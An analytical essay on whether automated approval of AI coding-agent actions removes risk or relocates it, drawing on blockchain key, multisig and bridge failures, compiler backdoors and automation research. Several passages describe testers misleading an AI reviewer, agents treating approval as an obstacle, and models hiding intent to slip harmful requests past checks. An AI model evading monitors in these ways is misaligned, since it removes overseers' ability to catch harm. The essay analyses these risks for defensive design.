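# Does removing human gatekeepers from AI control systems reduce risk or relocate it?

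## What human approvers do and what trustless systems promised

Oversight of AI systems often depends on a human gatekeeper, a person who must approve an action before it happens. For example, a programmer confirms a command before a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own) executes it, or an administrator approves a change to what the agent may access. Developers increasingly give this job to an automated check, which is software, often itself an AI model, that allows or blocks the action. Blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies, went through a comparable change earlier. Their designers wanted trustless systems, whose users would not have to trust any person or institution. Large losses followed anyway, many through powers that a few people still held.

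Replacing a human gatekeeper with software can remove risk, move it or concentrate it. Software removes the risk that an approver will let a bad command through because of fatigue, and the system is safer if nothing new goes wrong in its place. Automation can also move risk to another control point, which is any place from which someone can change, switch off or deceive a safeguard. An attacker who once had to fool the approver now looks for whoever can edit the check's settings, or for wording that misleads the check. Finally, automation can concentrate risk by turning many small failures into one large one.

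An invented example illustrates the last possibility. Suppose a hundred companies each employ an approver who independently has a 1% chance of missing a certain attack. If the attack reaches all of them, one company suffers on average, and the chance that all hundred suffer is practically nil. Now suppose all hundred instead use the same automated check, which has a 0.1% chance of missing the attack but, when it does, misses it everywhere. The average number of victims falls from one to 0.1, but the chance that every company suffers at once rises to one in a thousand. A system can thus become safer on average and more exposed to catastrophe at the same time, so the three answers are not mutually exclusive.

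### What gatekeepers approve

The most familiar gatekeepers approve an agent's actions one at a time. The coding agent Claude Code originally asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user compares the proposed action with what they wanted, then accepts or refuses it. They may know something the agent does not, such as that the folder it is about to delete holds the only copy of something. But developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and people pay less attention as the requests pile up, a problem called approval fatigue.

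Other gatekeepers decide whether to release an agent's finished work. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe, one of its customers, that lets agents build and check the company's pricing pages without stopping at each command. Engineers then review the finished pull requests, which are bundles of proposed code changes, so one decision covers many actions. The reviewer may not see the steps that produced the code, so an agent that leaked a password along the way could still submit flawless code. A company's decision to release a new AI model is the same type of approval, with much higher stakes.

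Other people approve changes to the rules. An administrator of Claude Code can set the default mode for a whole organisation, switch automatic approval off, or add actions that the check must refuse whatever a user asks. Administrators make these decisions rarely, but each one applies to every later session. Ordinary users can also approve rule changes without realising it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed its coding agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with the word "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so that one approval covers almost anything the computer can do.

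### What takes the gatekeeper's place

Engineers can fix limits in advance. Codex runs in a sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the computer's operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project and the agent has no network access. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that OpenAI adds for its own use, which lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks forbidden ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Within such limits, nobody has to judge each action as it happens. But a fixed rule applies the same way whatever the action is for, so it will stop a harmless download and let the agent ruin the files inside the project folder.

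A check before each action brings judgement back. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a second AI agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects, and gives reasons when it refuses so that Codex can look for a safer route. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two agents separate because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the team does not expect software of this kind to give firm guarantees. A model hiding its intentions could also phrase a harmful request innocently, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

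For that reason they want to use other methods as well, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A monitor that works from records afterward can cover a whole session, while a check covers one request. Anthropic's safety pipeline flags some sessions for review, and in mid-2026 the company had a model grade a set of these on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Such a grade comes after the database rows have been deleted, but a late monitor still gives people a chance to repair the damage and to tighten the limits, or the check, before the next session.

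All of these arrangements still involve people. They wrote the sandbox rules, chose the reviewing model and its policy, and decided what the monitor should count as harm. Claude Code brings back the manual prompts after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. Blockchain designers hoped to go further and leave nobody in such a position.

### The promise of doing without trust

In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001, later revised), the computer scientist Nick Szabo criticised a common assumption in security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages or money safely. Designers often dealt with the hardest part of a protocol by assuming a "trusted third party", an outside organisation on whose honesty and competence everything else depends. Szabo regarded that assumption as a hole in the design. His main example was the certificate authority, a company that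 vouches for the identity of websites and users. The best-known one charged several hundred dollars for a certificate when the encryption code cost a few dollars, and its procedure for checking identities was far more vulnerable to attack than the encryption. Szabo also adopted other researchers' proposal to replace the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to".

In his view, the best third party "is one that does not exist". Failing that, designers should automate its work and spread it among the participants, so that only some of them need to behave reliably.

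Szabo's claim was narrower than his title. He conceded that no protocol is fully free of trust assumptions, and he expected designers would usually replace a complicated third party with simpler ones plus mathematics. One of his examples is remote attestation, in which special hardware lets a user verify from a distance which program a server is running. The user no longer has to take the operator's word for it, but does have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Szabo counted this as progress because the manufacturer plays no part in running the server. It may well be, but some of the risk has moved from one company to another. His evidence concerns cost and unreliability more than measured losses, so the essay is an argument about good design and leaves open how much safer the results would be.

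Seven years later, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto designed a form of money along these lines. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) described electronic cash that people could send to each other without a financial institution, based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust".

The proof starts with a pair of keys. The private key is a large secret number, and the public key is a matching number that the owner can show to anyone. The owner signs a payment with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing it requires the private key. This settles who may spend a coin, but it doesn't stop an owner from signing the same coin over to two people. A bank prevents that by keeping a record of payments, a job that Bitcoin gives to the whole network. Users announce every payment publicly, and computers collect the payments into blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint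 of the block before it. To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of trial and error, though other computers can check the solution in a single step. The network treats the longest chain of blocks as the true history.

An attacker who wants to take back a payment must rebuild the chain from that payment onwards and overtake everyone else. Let *p* be the probability that an honest computer finds the next block and *q* = 1 − *p* the probability that the attacker does. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind will ever catch up with probability

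(*q*/*p*)^*z* if *p* > *q*, and 1 if *p* ≤ *q*.

Nakamoto then allowed for the blocks that an attacker might prepare in secret while the recipient waits. To keep the chance of a successful reversal below 0.1%, the recipient must wait for five blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 blocks if the attacker has 30%, and 340 if the attacker has 45%. No wait is long enough if the attacker has half or more.

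So instead of relying on a bank, users rely on honest participants controlling most of the computing power. While they do, the risk shrinks quickly with every block. If they lose that majority, all users are exposed at once. Even then, an attacker can only take back their own recent payments, because honest computers reject any payment without the owner's valid signature. The design has no comparable safeguard against the theft of a private key. A thief who has the key can sign payments as validly as the owner, and those payments are impractical to reverse.

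### Keys, contracts and bridges

Later blockchains, most notably Ethereum, added smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain that can hold assets. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He et al., 2025) explains that Ethereum has two types of account. A private key controls an ordinary account, and only ordinary accounts can start transactions. A contract account holds publicly readable code that runs when someone calls it. Nobody can edit that code once it is on the chain. A lending contract, for example, can take deposits, charge interest and hold collateral without a clerk.

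Someone usually still has to choose which assets the contract accepts, set the interest rules, or halt everything in an emergency. The code typically runs these functions only if the caller's address matches one on record. The key that controls that address is a privileged key. In *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler (2023) write that trusting the owners includes trusting how they look after their keys. They point out that scanning software can find the code that grants a power, but an auditor has to find out how carefully its holder guards the key.

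A multisig divides control among several keyholders and requires a set number of them to sign, say three out of five. A thief then needs three keys, and the group can lose two without locking itself out. But anyone who collects three signatures immediately has full control. According to *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk*, by the security company Trail of Bits, a multisig makes a takeover less likely but does not limit the damage.

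A timelock imposes a delay between the approval of a change and its effect. During the delay, users can withdraw their money and a security team can cancel the change, provided that somebody is watching. Urgent repairs are delayed just as long, so Trail of Bits advises designers to keep the power to pause a contract outside the timelock and to require relatively few signatures for it, which leaves a small group with an emergency power.

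Bridges exist because blockchains cannot read one another's records. Suppose a user wants to spend ten coins from chain A on chain B. She sends them to the bridge's contract on chain A, which locks them, and the bridge creates ten matching tokens on chain B. When she gives up the tokens, the bridge releases the coins. The tokens keep their value only as long as the coins remain locked.

Chain B cannot read chain A's records directly, so a verifier has to attest that the deposit took place. According to *Bridges*, a guide for Ethereum developers, "trusted" bridges rely on an outside group to do this, such as a multisig, while "trustless" ones rely on the connected chains' validators, the computers that already confirm their transactions. Trusted bridges tend to be quick and cheap and to connect many chains, but they are less secure. A false attestation can release coins for a deposit that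 never happened. A handful of signers may therefore control the link between two chains that each depend on a large network.

### An upgradeable contract, step by step

Code that nobody can edit is also code that nobody can repair. Developers got round this by separating the contract that users deal with from the code that does the work. The popular "proxy pattern", which Ethereum's developer guide *Upgrading smart contracts* covers in detail, works like this:

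1. Developers place two contracts on the chain. The proxy has a fixed address and holds the users' balances. The logic contract holds the working rules, for example who may withdraw how much.
2. The proxy keeps a record of the logic contract's address.
3. A user calls the proxy to make a withdrawal. The proxy has no withdrawal function of its own, so it forwards the call to the address on record.
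4. The forwarding instruction, *delegatecall*, runs the logic contract's code as though it were part of the proxy. That code can therefore read and change the proxy's balances.
5. To upgrade, the holder of the upgrade power replaces the address on record. From the next call onwards, users meet new rules at the old address, with the old balances.

Each contract's code is unchanged, so the blockchain's guarantee still holds in the strict sense. Only a pointer has changed. The new rules may fix a dangerous bug, but they may also let a single account withdraw everything, and studying the old code before depositing does not protect a user against that.

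The Ethereum standard *ERC 1967* makes the arrangement easier to inspect. It specifies where a proxy stores the addresses of its logic contract and of the administrator who may replace that contract, so anyone can look them up. It also recommends that the proxy issue a public notice when either address changes, but the notice is optional and comes with the change, not before it. The standard also allows for a "beacon", a single contract where many proxies look up the address of their code. A developer can repair a hundred wallets by changing one entry in the beacon, but anyone who gains control of the beacon can take over all hundred the same way.

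The administrator's address may belong to one person's key, to a multisig, or to a timelock that a multisig controls. The proxy forwards calls identically in each case, so a user who never looks up the administrator will not notice the difference. With the timelock, users have the length of the delay to read the new code and withdraw their money, but the holder of a single key can change the code immediately.

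## Theory of when automation removes a risk and when it moves it

A careful user can read an upgradeable contract's current code and look up its administrator, but has to rely on other software to do both. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that software can contain a back door that leaves no trace in any code a person would normally read.

### Code that nobody can check by reading

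Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs. The compiler is a program too. Unix's developers wrote their C compiler in C, the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. Thompson's attack uses that loop:

1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates Unix's login program, these lines insert a back door, so that the login program accepts either the correct password or one that the attacker knows. At this stage, anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice.
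2. The attacker adds a second set of lines, which act when the compiler translates a new version of itself. They insert both sets into the new binary.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both additions from the source code.

From then on, the compiler's clean source code produces a compromised compiler, which turns the login program's clean source code into a compromised login program. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can meet that standard, so a user who trusts published code instead of an operator ends up trusting whoever made the tools that built it. Automated checks have the same problem, because an engineer who reads a check's policy file learns little if someone has altered the program that loads it.

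Thompson demonstrated that such an attack is possible, which tells us nothing about how often anyone carries it out.

### Someone still makes the rules

*The blockchain paradox* (Lehdonvirta, 2016) distinguishes enforcing rules from making them. In a state, the legislature makes the laws and the bureaucracy enforces them. SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages, enforces rules for which its board of directors is ultimately responsible. Bitcoin's computers may enforce its rules with complete impartiality, but that does little to protect users if somebody changes the rules.

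In practice, a core team of developers releases new versions of Bitcoin's software. The few people who run the large mining pools, which combine many computers' power to add blocks, also have a lot of influence. Bitcoin had no formal process for settling disagreements between them, and a dispute over the maximum block size became a public fight. Users who dislike a decision can move to a fork, a copy of the system with different rules. But money is more useful when more people accept it, so users tend to stay with the largest network even if they prefer other rules.

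Designers could make a protocol's rules permanent, but according to *Vulnerabilities that arise from poor governance in Distributed Ledger Technologies* (2024), nobody could then patch the protocol, just as nobody can patch an uneditable contract.

Lehdonvirta extends the argument to what he calls the governance paradox. He argues that once a blockchain has a good way of making rules, its users already trust somebody, so they might as well let a trusted party enforce the rules too. But users who have to trust a rule-making board still seem to gain by not having to trust a bank to enforce the rules. The bank handles every payment and could cheat or make a mistake on any of them, while the board acts far less often and can publish each change in advance.

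Nearly a decade later, *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* (2025), by the finance professor Daniel Ferreira, argued that blockchains moved trust from banks and governments to developers, foundations and companies. Bitmain, for example, controls about 75% of the world market for Bitcoin mining equipment. In Ethereum, 93% of a community vote supported a change to the mining algorithm, but the proposal failed after financial projects on the chain opposed it and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder whose statements had no formal force, mildly disapproved in public. The companies that produce blocks for another blockchain, EOS, adopted a new constitution in 2019 on a turnout of 1.74%, although the old one required 15%. *In Code We Trust* (2025), by the legal scholar Gazi, also found significant centralisation in how the major networks make decisions.

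In an essay for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Ferreira doubts that cleverer design would make such people unnecessary. Ferreira lists the obstacles designers face, including unforeseen events, complexity and human fallibility, and asks why computer scientists would be infallible.

These cases show that informal power exists and that written rules do not always contain it. But they are a handful of prominent disputes, and we have no comparable count for banks, so we can't infer from them whether users ended up safer. The new power is also narrower in some respects, since Buterin could discourage a change of algorithm but could not sign a payment with somebody else's key.

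### Operators out of practice

Automation also leaves some people on call in case it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) examines their role in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators typically have to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.

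Taking over requires practice because physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, and the next generation of operators may never acquire it. An operator also needs a mental picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to build up that picture. An operator who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that time, and emergencies call for more skill than ordinary operation.

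Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules.

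Claude Code's return to manual prompts after repeated refusals seems to have a weakness, because a developer who has not looked at the session for an hour must suddenly judge an agent's requests without having followed the work that led to them.

Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for rare faults because of the half-hour limit. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the damage would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested that operators practice on simulators or take manual control for a short period in each shift. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs a person.

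Her examples involve steering physical processes. The part of her argument about manual dexterity applies poorly to software, since approving a command takes none, but the part about needing to know the project and its current state applies much better.

People may also do useful work that nobody measures. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their procedures and automated systems would work without it. If so, replacing a human approver with an automated check that blocks as many bad commands could still leave a system worse off, because the approver was also noticing and fixing other problems.

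### Why moved trust can still be safer

Even if all four arguments are right, automation can still be worthwhile. Szabo considered it "a big win" to replace a complicated trusted party with simpler ones, even when some trust remains. Specialists can formally analyse a protocol and audit the software against that analysis in the time it takes to develop an ordinary product. It takes much more to find out whether a new institution will hold up over the long term.

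Designers can sometimes remove a trusted party without replacing it. SSL, a protocol for securing websites, relied on certificate authorities to stop an impostor from intercepting the first exchange of keys. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, left that exchange unprotected. Szabo knew of no case of anyone exploiting this to breach an SSH user's privacy. An absence of known attacks is weak evidence, but if he was right, SSH's designers avoided a large expense and accepted very little risk.

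Trust also comes in degrees. Buterin's essay *Trust Models*, republished by HackerNoon, compares them by how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many. A conventional company is "1 of 1", since everything depends on it. A blockchain needs an honest majority. Other systems are "1 of N", where one honest participant among many is enough, for instance to prove that a record is false. Buterin considers "1 of N" much closer to trusting nobody than to trusting a single company. He also asks what happens if the trust is misplaced, because a user who cannot withdraw coins for a day has lost far less than one whose coins are gone. On this scale, a business that relies entirely on one vendor's automated check is still at "1 of 1", however accurate the check is.

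Moving trust is most likely to reduce risk if the new control points are fewer, easier to inspect and better guarded. Having fewer points helps when an attacker needs to compromise only one. Suppose any of 50 administrators can loosen a company's rules for coding agents, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of having their password stolen. The chance that at least one password is stolen in a year is about 40%. With three administrators, it is about 3%.

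Inspection has improved even for Thompson's problem. GNU Guix, a system for building and installing free software, used to start from roughly 250 MB of ready-made binary code, which the project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* describes as practically impossible to audit. The developers then reduced that code in stages. The project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that more than 22,000 packages now trace back to a 357-byte program, which is short enough for a specialist to examine by hand. The processor's microcode could still have a flaw, and Thompson expected a well-placed bug there to be almost impossible to detect.

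David A. Wheeler offers a different defence in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect binary bit by bit. If the build is repeatable and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical. The auditor still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same back door, but that is much easier to believe than that a single compiler has no back door at all.

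A timelock on changes to a check's settings would help guard the check by giving other people time to cancel a bad change before it takes effect. An approver who clicks "yes" by mistake has no such delay as protection.

### A simple model

A short formula can combine the two sides of the argument. It is only an illustration, and most of the numbers below are invented. Over some period,

Expected loss = *N*·*q*·*m*·*L* + *c*·*D*

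where

- *N* is the number of actions that an agent proposes,
- *q* is the share of them that are dangerous,
- *m* is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that the approver or check lets through,
- *L* is the loss from each miss,
- *c* is the chance that someone compromises the control point, and
- *D* is the loss if they do.

The first term covers everyday mistakes. The second covers the risk that somebody misuses whatever the safeguard depends on, which is what worried Thompson, Lehdonvirta and Ferreira.

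Let *N* = 10,000 and *q* = 0.001, so that ten of the actions are dangerous. Let *L* = 1 and *D* = 1,000. For the miss rates, take 86.4% for people and 11% for an automated check, from a coding study that Anthropic ran with paid testers. The everyday losses are then

- people: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.864 × 1 = 8.64
- automated check: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.11 × 1 = 1.10

Automation saves about 7.5 units. It stops paying if it adds more than 7.54 / 1,000, or about 0.75 percentage points, to *c*. In general,

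break-even increase in *c* = *N*·*q*·(*m*(people) − *m*(automated))·*L* / *D*

Only the increase in *c* matters, because a system with human approvers also has settings and administrators that an attacker could target. If automation comes with fewer or better-guarded control points, *c* may even fall, in which case both terms improve and there is no trade-off.

The everyday saving is fairly robust. Automation may increase *N*, since people get more done. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted Claude Code's automatic approval, users submit about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous actions also rise by 25%, the break-even figure falls only from 0.75 to 0.73 percentage points. *L* may also rise if, as Bainbridge feared, people become worse at repairing the damage. But each miss would have to do almost eight times as much damage to cancel the everyday saving.

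The break-even figure is far more sensitive to *D*. If a compromise costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, automation can add at most 0.075 percentage points to *c* and still break even.

*c* is also the hardest number to measure. Researchers can estimate a miss rate by showing people a thousand dangerous commands, but they cannot stage a thousand realistic takeovers of a company's control system. Estimating *c* from past experience would be slow, because even if *c* stays constant, an analyst would need about 400 independent periods without a compromise to be 95% confident that it is below 0.75%. Observations from a hundred companies that use the same check are not independent, because one compromise could affect them all.

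An attacker who finds wording that reliably misleads the check can use it wherever the check runs, and the miss rate for that attack rises to nearly 100%. This discovery belongs in *c*·*D*, along with stolen passwords and altered settings, even though it involves no break-in.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

Suppose *c* is zero with human approvers and automation raises it by exactly the break-even amount. Both systems then lose 8.64 units per period on average. If ten actions are dangerous in each period, the human approvers never lose more than ten units, and about 86% of the time they lose eight, nine or ten. The automated system loses about one unit in more than 99% of periods, but roughly once in 133 periods it loses about 1,000.

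Someone who only cares about the average would be indifferent between human approvers and automation. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 500 units should prefer human approvers, because it always survives with them and eventually fails with automation. It should accept automation only if the added risk is well below 0.75 percentage points, even though most of its years would be much better under automation.

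If a hundred such companies share one check, the break-even figure doesn't change, because the saving and the loss both grow a hundredfold. But the worst case becomes a single loss of 100,000 units. A more valuable target may also attract more capable attackers, which would raise *c*.

### Failures with a shared cause

An obvious way to lower *c* is to divide a control point among several people. Take a multisig that needs five of nine keys, as the Ronin bridge did before thieves emptied it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, and the keys are independent of one another, the chance of obtaining at least five is

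Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(9 − *k*) ≈ 0.000033

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keys out of nine. That is about 1 in 30,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key.

Now suppose that five of the keys sit on the same company's servers, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into them. The multisig still requires five signatures, but it is no safer than one key, because the chance of losing control is at least 5%, about 1,500 times higher than before.

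Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, who study digital control systems, describe it in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022) as the simultaneous failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism". Here the break-in is the cause, and the shared servers are the mechanism that lets it reach five keys.

Even a small risk shared by all the keys matters. Reliability engineers often measure shared risk with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures with a cause common to all the components. Suppose the beta factor is 1%, meaning that 1% of each key's 5% risk comes from an event that would expose all nine keys, such as a flaw in the signing software they all use. The chance of losing control then rises from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 1,900. Requiring a sixth signature would barely help, because the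 same event would expose that key too.

Two automated checks that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss only 1.2% if their errors were independent, but 11% if they missed the same actions. AI models may well share some of their errors. Human approvers can also fail together, since a whole team may approve the same bad command if they are all rushing to meet one deadline and the prompt describes the command misleadingly.

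## Blockchain failures through keys, signers and verifiers

The Ronin bridge connected Ethereum to a smaller blockchain that the company Sky Mavis had built for its game Axie Infinity. Five of the bridge's nine validators had to sign before it released any money. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators and could also sign for a fifth, so a thief could get enough signatures by compromising one company rather than five separate parties. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's supporters. In November 2021, when the game had more players than its network could comfortably handle, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

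In March 2022 attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took its four keys. The same break-in let them use the leftover permission to get the fifth signature. They withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $600 million when Sky Mavis disclosed the theft. The company noticed only after six days, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

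Multichain, a bridge that moved assets between dozens of blockchains, split its key into shares on different servers, but the team revealed in July 2023 that all of those servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The bridge used multi-party computation, which lets the servers sign together without ever assembling the whole key. This seemed to offer stronger protection, and users could reasonably conclude that no one person could move their deposits. Chinese police had detained Zhaojun in May and confiscated his devices, and the rest of the team had no access of their own. On July 6 and 7, about $125 million left the bridge. In its account, the team did not identify who had moved it.

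The mathematics of splitting Multichain's key may have been sound, but one man controlled all the shares. Users could not have discovered this by studying Multichain's contracts, because a blockchain does not record who rents a server.

### Bybit and Drift: the right people signed

Bybit is an exchange that holds coins for its customers, who knew they had to trust it. They relied on it to keep its reserves in "cold storage", where the keys stay offline and a multisig requires several signers to approve each transfer. The signers prepared and inspected transfers on a web page provided by another company, Safe, so anyone who could alter that page could control what the signers saw.

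In February 2025 attackers gained that ability through a Safe developer's access. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets, with the correct address. They were actually approving a change that pointed the wallet to a new logic contract, which is also how developers upgrade contracts. The new code let the attackers empty the wallet. Bybit covered the loss of about $1.5 billion so that its customers did not have to. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group that investigators also link to the KelpDAO theft.

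The signers kept their keys throughout. Each held a device that displays a transaction before signing it, but the devices showed the real instruction in a form few people can read. The signers therefore depended on the web page, and an extra signer looking at the same page would probably have made the same mistake.

Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in a similar way on April 1, 2026. Its users relied on contracts that limited withdrawals and restricted which assets could serve as loan collateral, but a five-member Security Council could change all of those rules. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two members could approve a change, and it took effect immediately.

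The attackers spent months winning the trust of people at Drift. They posed as a trading firm, met contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* by the law firm Travers Smith. They then got two council members to sign transactions in advance without understanding their effects. *Inside the Drift Exploit*, by Range, explains that a signature on an ordinary Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a durable nonce, a feature that keeps a signature valid until someone cancels it. It has legitimate uses, such as signing on an offline computer, but it also let the attackers collect signatures in March and choose when to use them.

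On March 27 the council replaced a member, which invalidated the signatures the attackers had already collected. By March 30 they had two valid signatures again. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attackers, because signers expect administrative requests during a handover.

On April 1 the attackers used the signatures to make themselves administrator. They set Drift's contracts to accept a worthless token as collateral, took control of the source that reported its price, and loosened the withdrawal limits. They then borrowed real assets against the token, draining the platform in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. An administrator was allowed to take every step that followed the takeover.

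If each of the five council members had an independent 5% chance of being deceived, an attacker would have a 2.3% chance of deceiving at least two of them. That is less than half the risk of relying on a single signer, but a small improvement for an arrangement that appears to have five people guarding the money. The real members' chances of being deceived were not independent, since the same visitors could befriend several of them.

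A timelock would have given Drift a chance to cancel the change of administrator. Accounts differ on when the council lost that protection. Range says that the handover on March 27 removed an earlier delay, typically of 24 to 72 hours. QuiverCrypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit* dates the change to March 26. Trendflows' *A Six-Month Con, a Twelve-Minute Heist* contradicts itself by describing the new setup as having "retained" a zero delay and then discussing the delay's removal. BlockSec, whose analysis draws on blockchain records and Drift's own timeline, confirms that there was no delay on the day of the attack but does not date its removal. March 27 is the most likely date, though the evidence is thin. That would mean the council removed the delay five days before the attack.

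The attackers may have done more than deceive people. BlockSec says that the signers' keys were not compromised, and Drift itself thought deception was the likely cause, according to The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*. But *Drift Protocol Exploit*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the compromise of devices and credentials as the first stage of the attack. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker who controls a signer's computer can change what the signer sees without copying the key.

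### KelpDAO: one verifier's word

People at Bybit and Drift at least had a transaction in front of them before the money moved. At KelpDAO, software made the decision.

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn rewards. A contract on Ethereum held rsETH in escrow to back the rsETH on other blockchains, and released some whenever it received a valid message that someone was moving tokens back to Ethereum. The messages travelled through LayerZero, which many applications use to communicate between blockchains.

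According to LayerZero Labs, nobody, including the company itself, can upgrade, pause or modify the contract that receives LayerZero's messages on each blockchain. Each application chooses its own verifiers, and the contracts reject a message unless all the verifiers it marked as required attest to it. An application with two required verifiers is therefore safe from a false attestation by one of them. The company regarded this as an improvement on early bridges, which had a single point of failure.

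Kelp, however, required only one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. That verifier alone could therefore approve any withdrawal from an escrow that held $1.07 billion at the time, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). Whoever held the private key to one ordinary account could also change which verifiers Kelp used, although the thieves did not need to do so.

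LayerZero calls its verifiers "decentralized verifier networks". This one consisted of several servers that had to sign together, but LayerZero Labs held all the keys, and the signing servers got their information about events on other blockchains from a shared set of data servers. Anyone who controlled the output of those data servers could obtain a valid attestation without access to any key.

LayerZero Labs describes how this happened on April 18, 2026:

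1. The attackers had deceived one of the company's developers and used the developer's access to reach two of its own data servers, which they altered.
2. They overwhelmed the outside data providers with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the two altered servers.
3. The altered servers reported a transfer from the blockchain Unichain that had never taken place. They gave this false report only to the verifier, and continued to send correct data to the company's monitoring tools.
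4. The verifier signed an attestation with its genuine keys.
5. The contracts on Ethereum found the one signature they required, and the escrow released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) called the Kelp DAO hack the largest crypto theft of the year so far. According to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, the verifier signed two more forged transfers worth over $100 million, but they failed because Kelp had paused its contracts.

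The harm also spread to people who had never used the bridge. The thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million in ether against it, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin. That left Aave facing between $123 million and $230 million in bad debt. Aave's contracts had no fault either. They accepted rsETH as collateral, but it was sound collateral only while the bridge was secure.

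LayerZero Labs later reviewed each of its defences and found that the signing keys had stayed secret and the contract had checked the signatures correctly. The verifier also waits until a transaction is old enough to count as final, but that rule didn't help because the transaction was fabricated. The two failures were Kelp's choice of a single verifier and the inadequate protection of the data servers, which the designers had assumed would return accurate data.

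While the verifier was attesting to the transfer, the monitoring tools had data showing that it did not exist. Comparing the two would have exposed the forgery. The company says it is now developing an alert for such mismatches, so it presumably did not have one. Even a perfectly accurate monitor is little help if it uses different data from the verifier and nothing compares them.

An audit would probably not have caught the problem. OpenZeppelin points out that smart contract auditors look for errors in the code and don't usually examine how a customer has configured an outside service. Runtime Verification found the weakness in a value that set the number of required verifiers to one, and remarks that "it was just a setting." Both firms sell services that they say would fill this gap, so they have a reason to stress it. But LayerZero reported that it found no error in the contracts, which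 supports their point.

### The dispute over the single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp, saying it had chosen one verifier despite LayerZero's consistent advice to use several. The statement said the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". It presented the theft as evidence for the protocol's design, because applications choose their own verifiers and the loss was confined to one application.

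Kelp replied on April 20 that the single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. Kelp also said the two teams had been in contact since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never specifically told it to change the setting.

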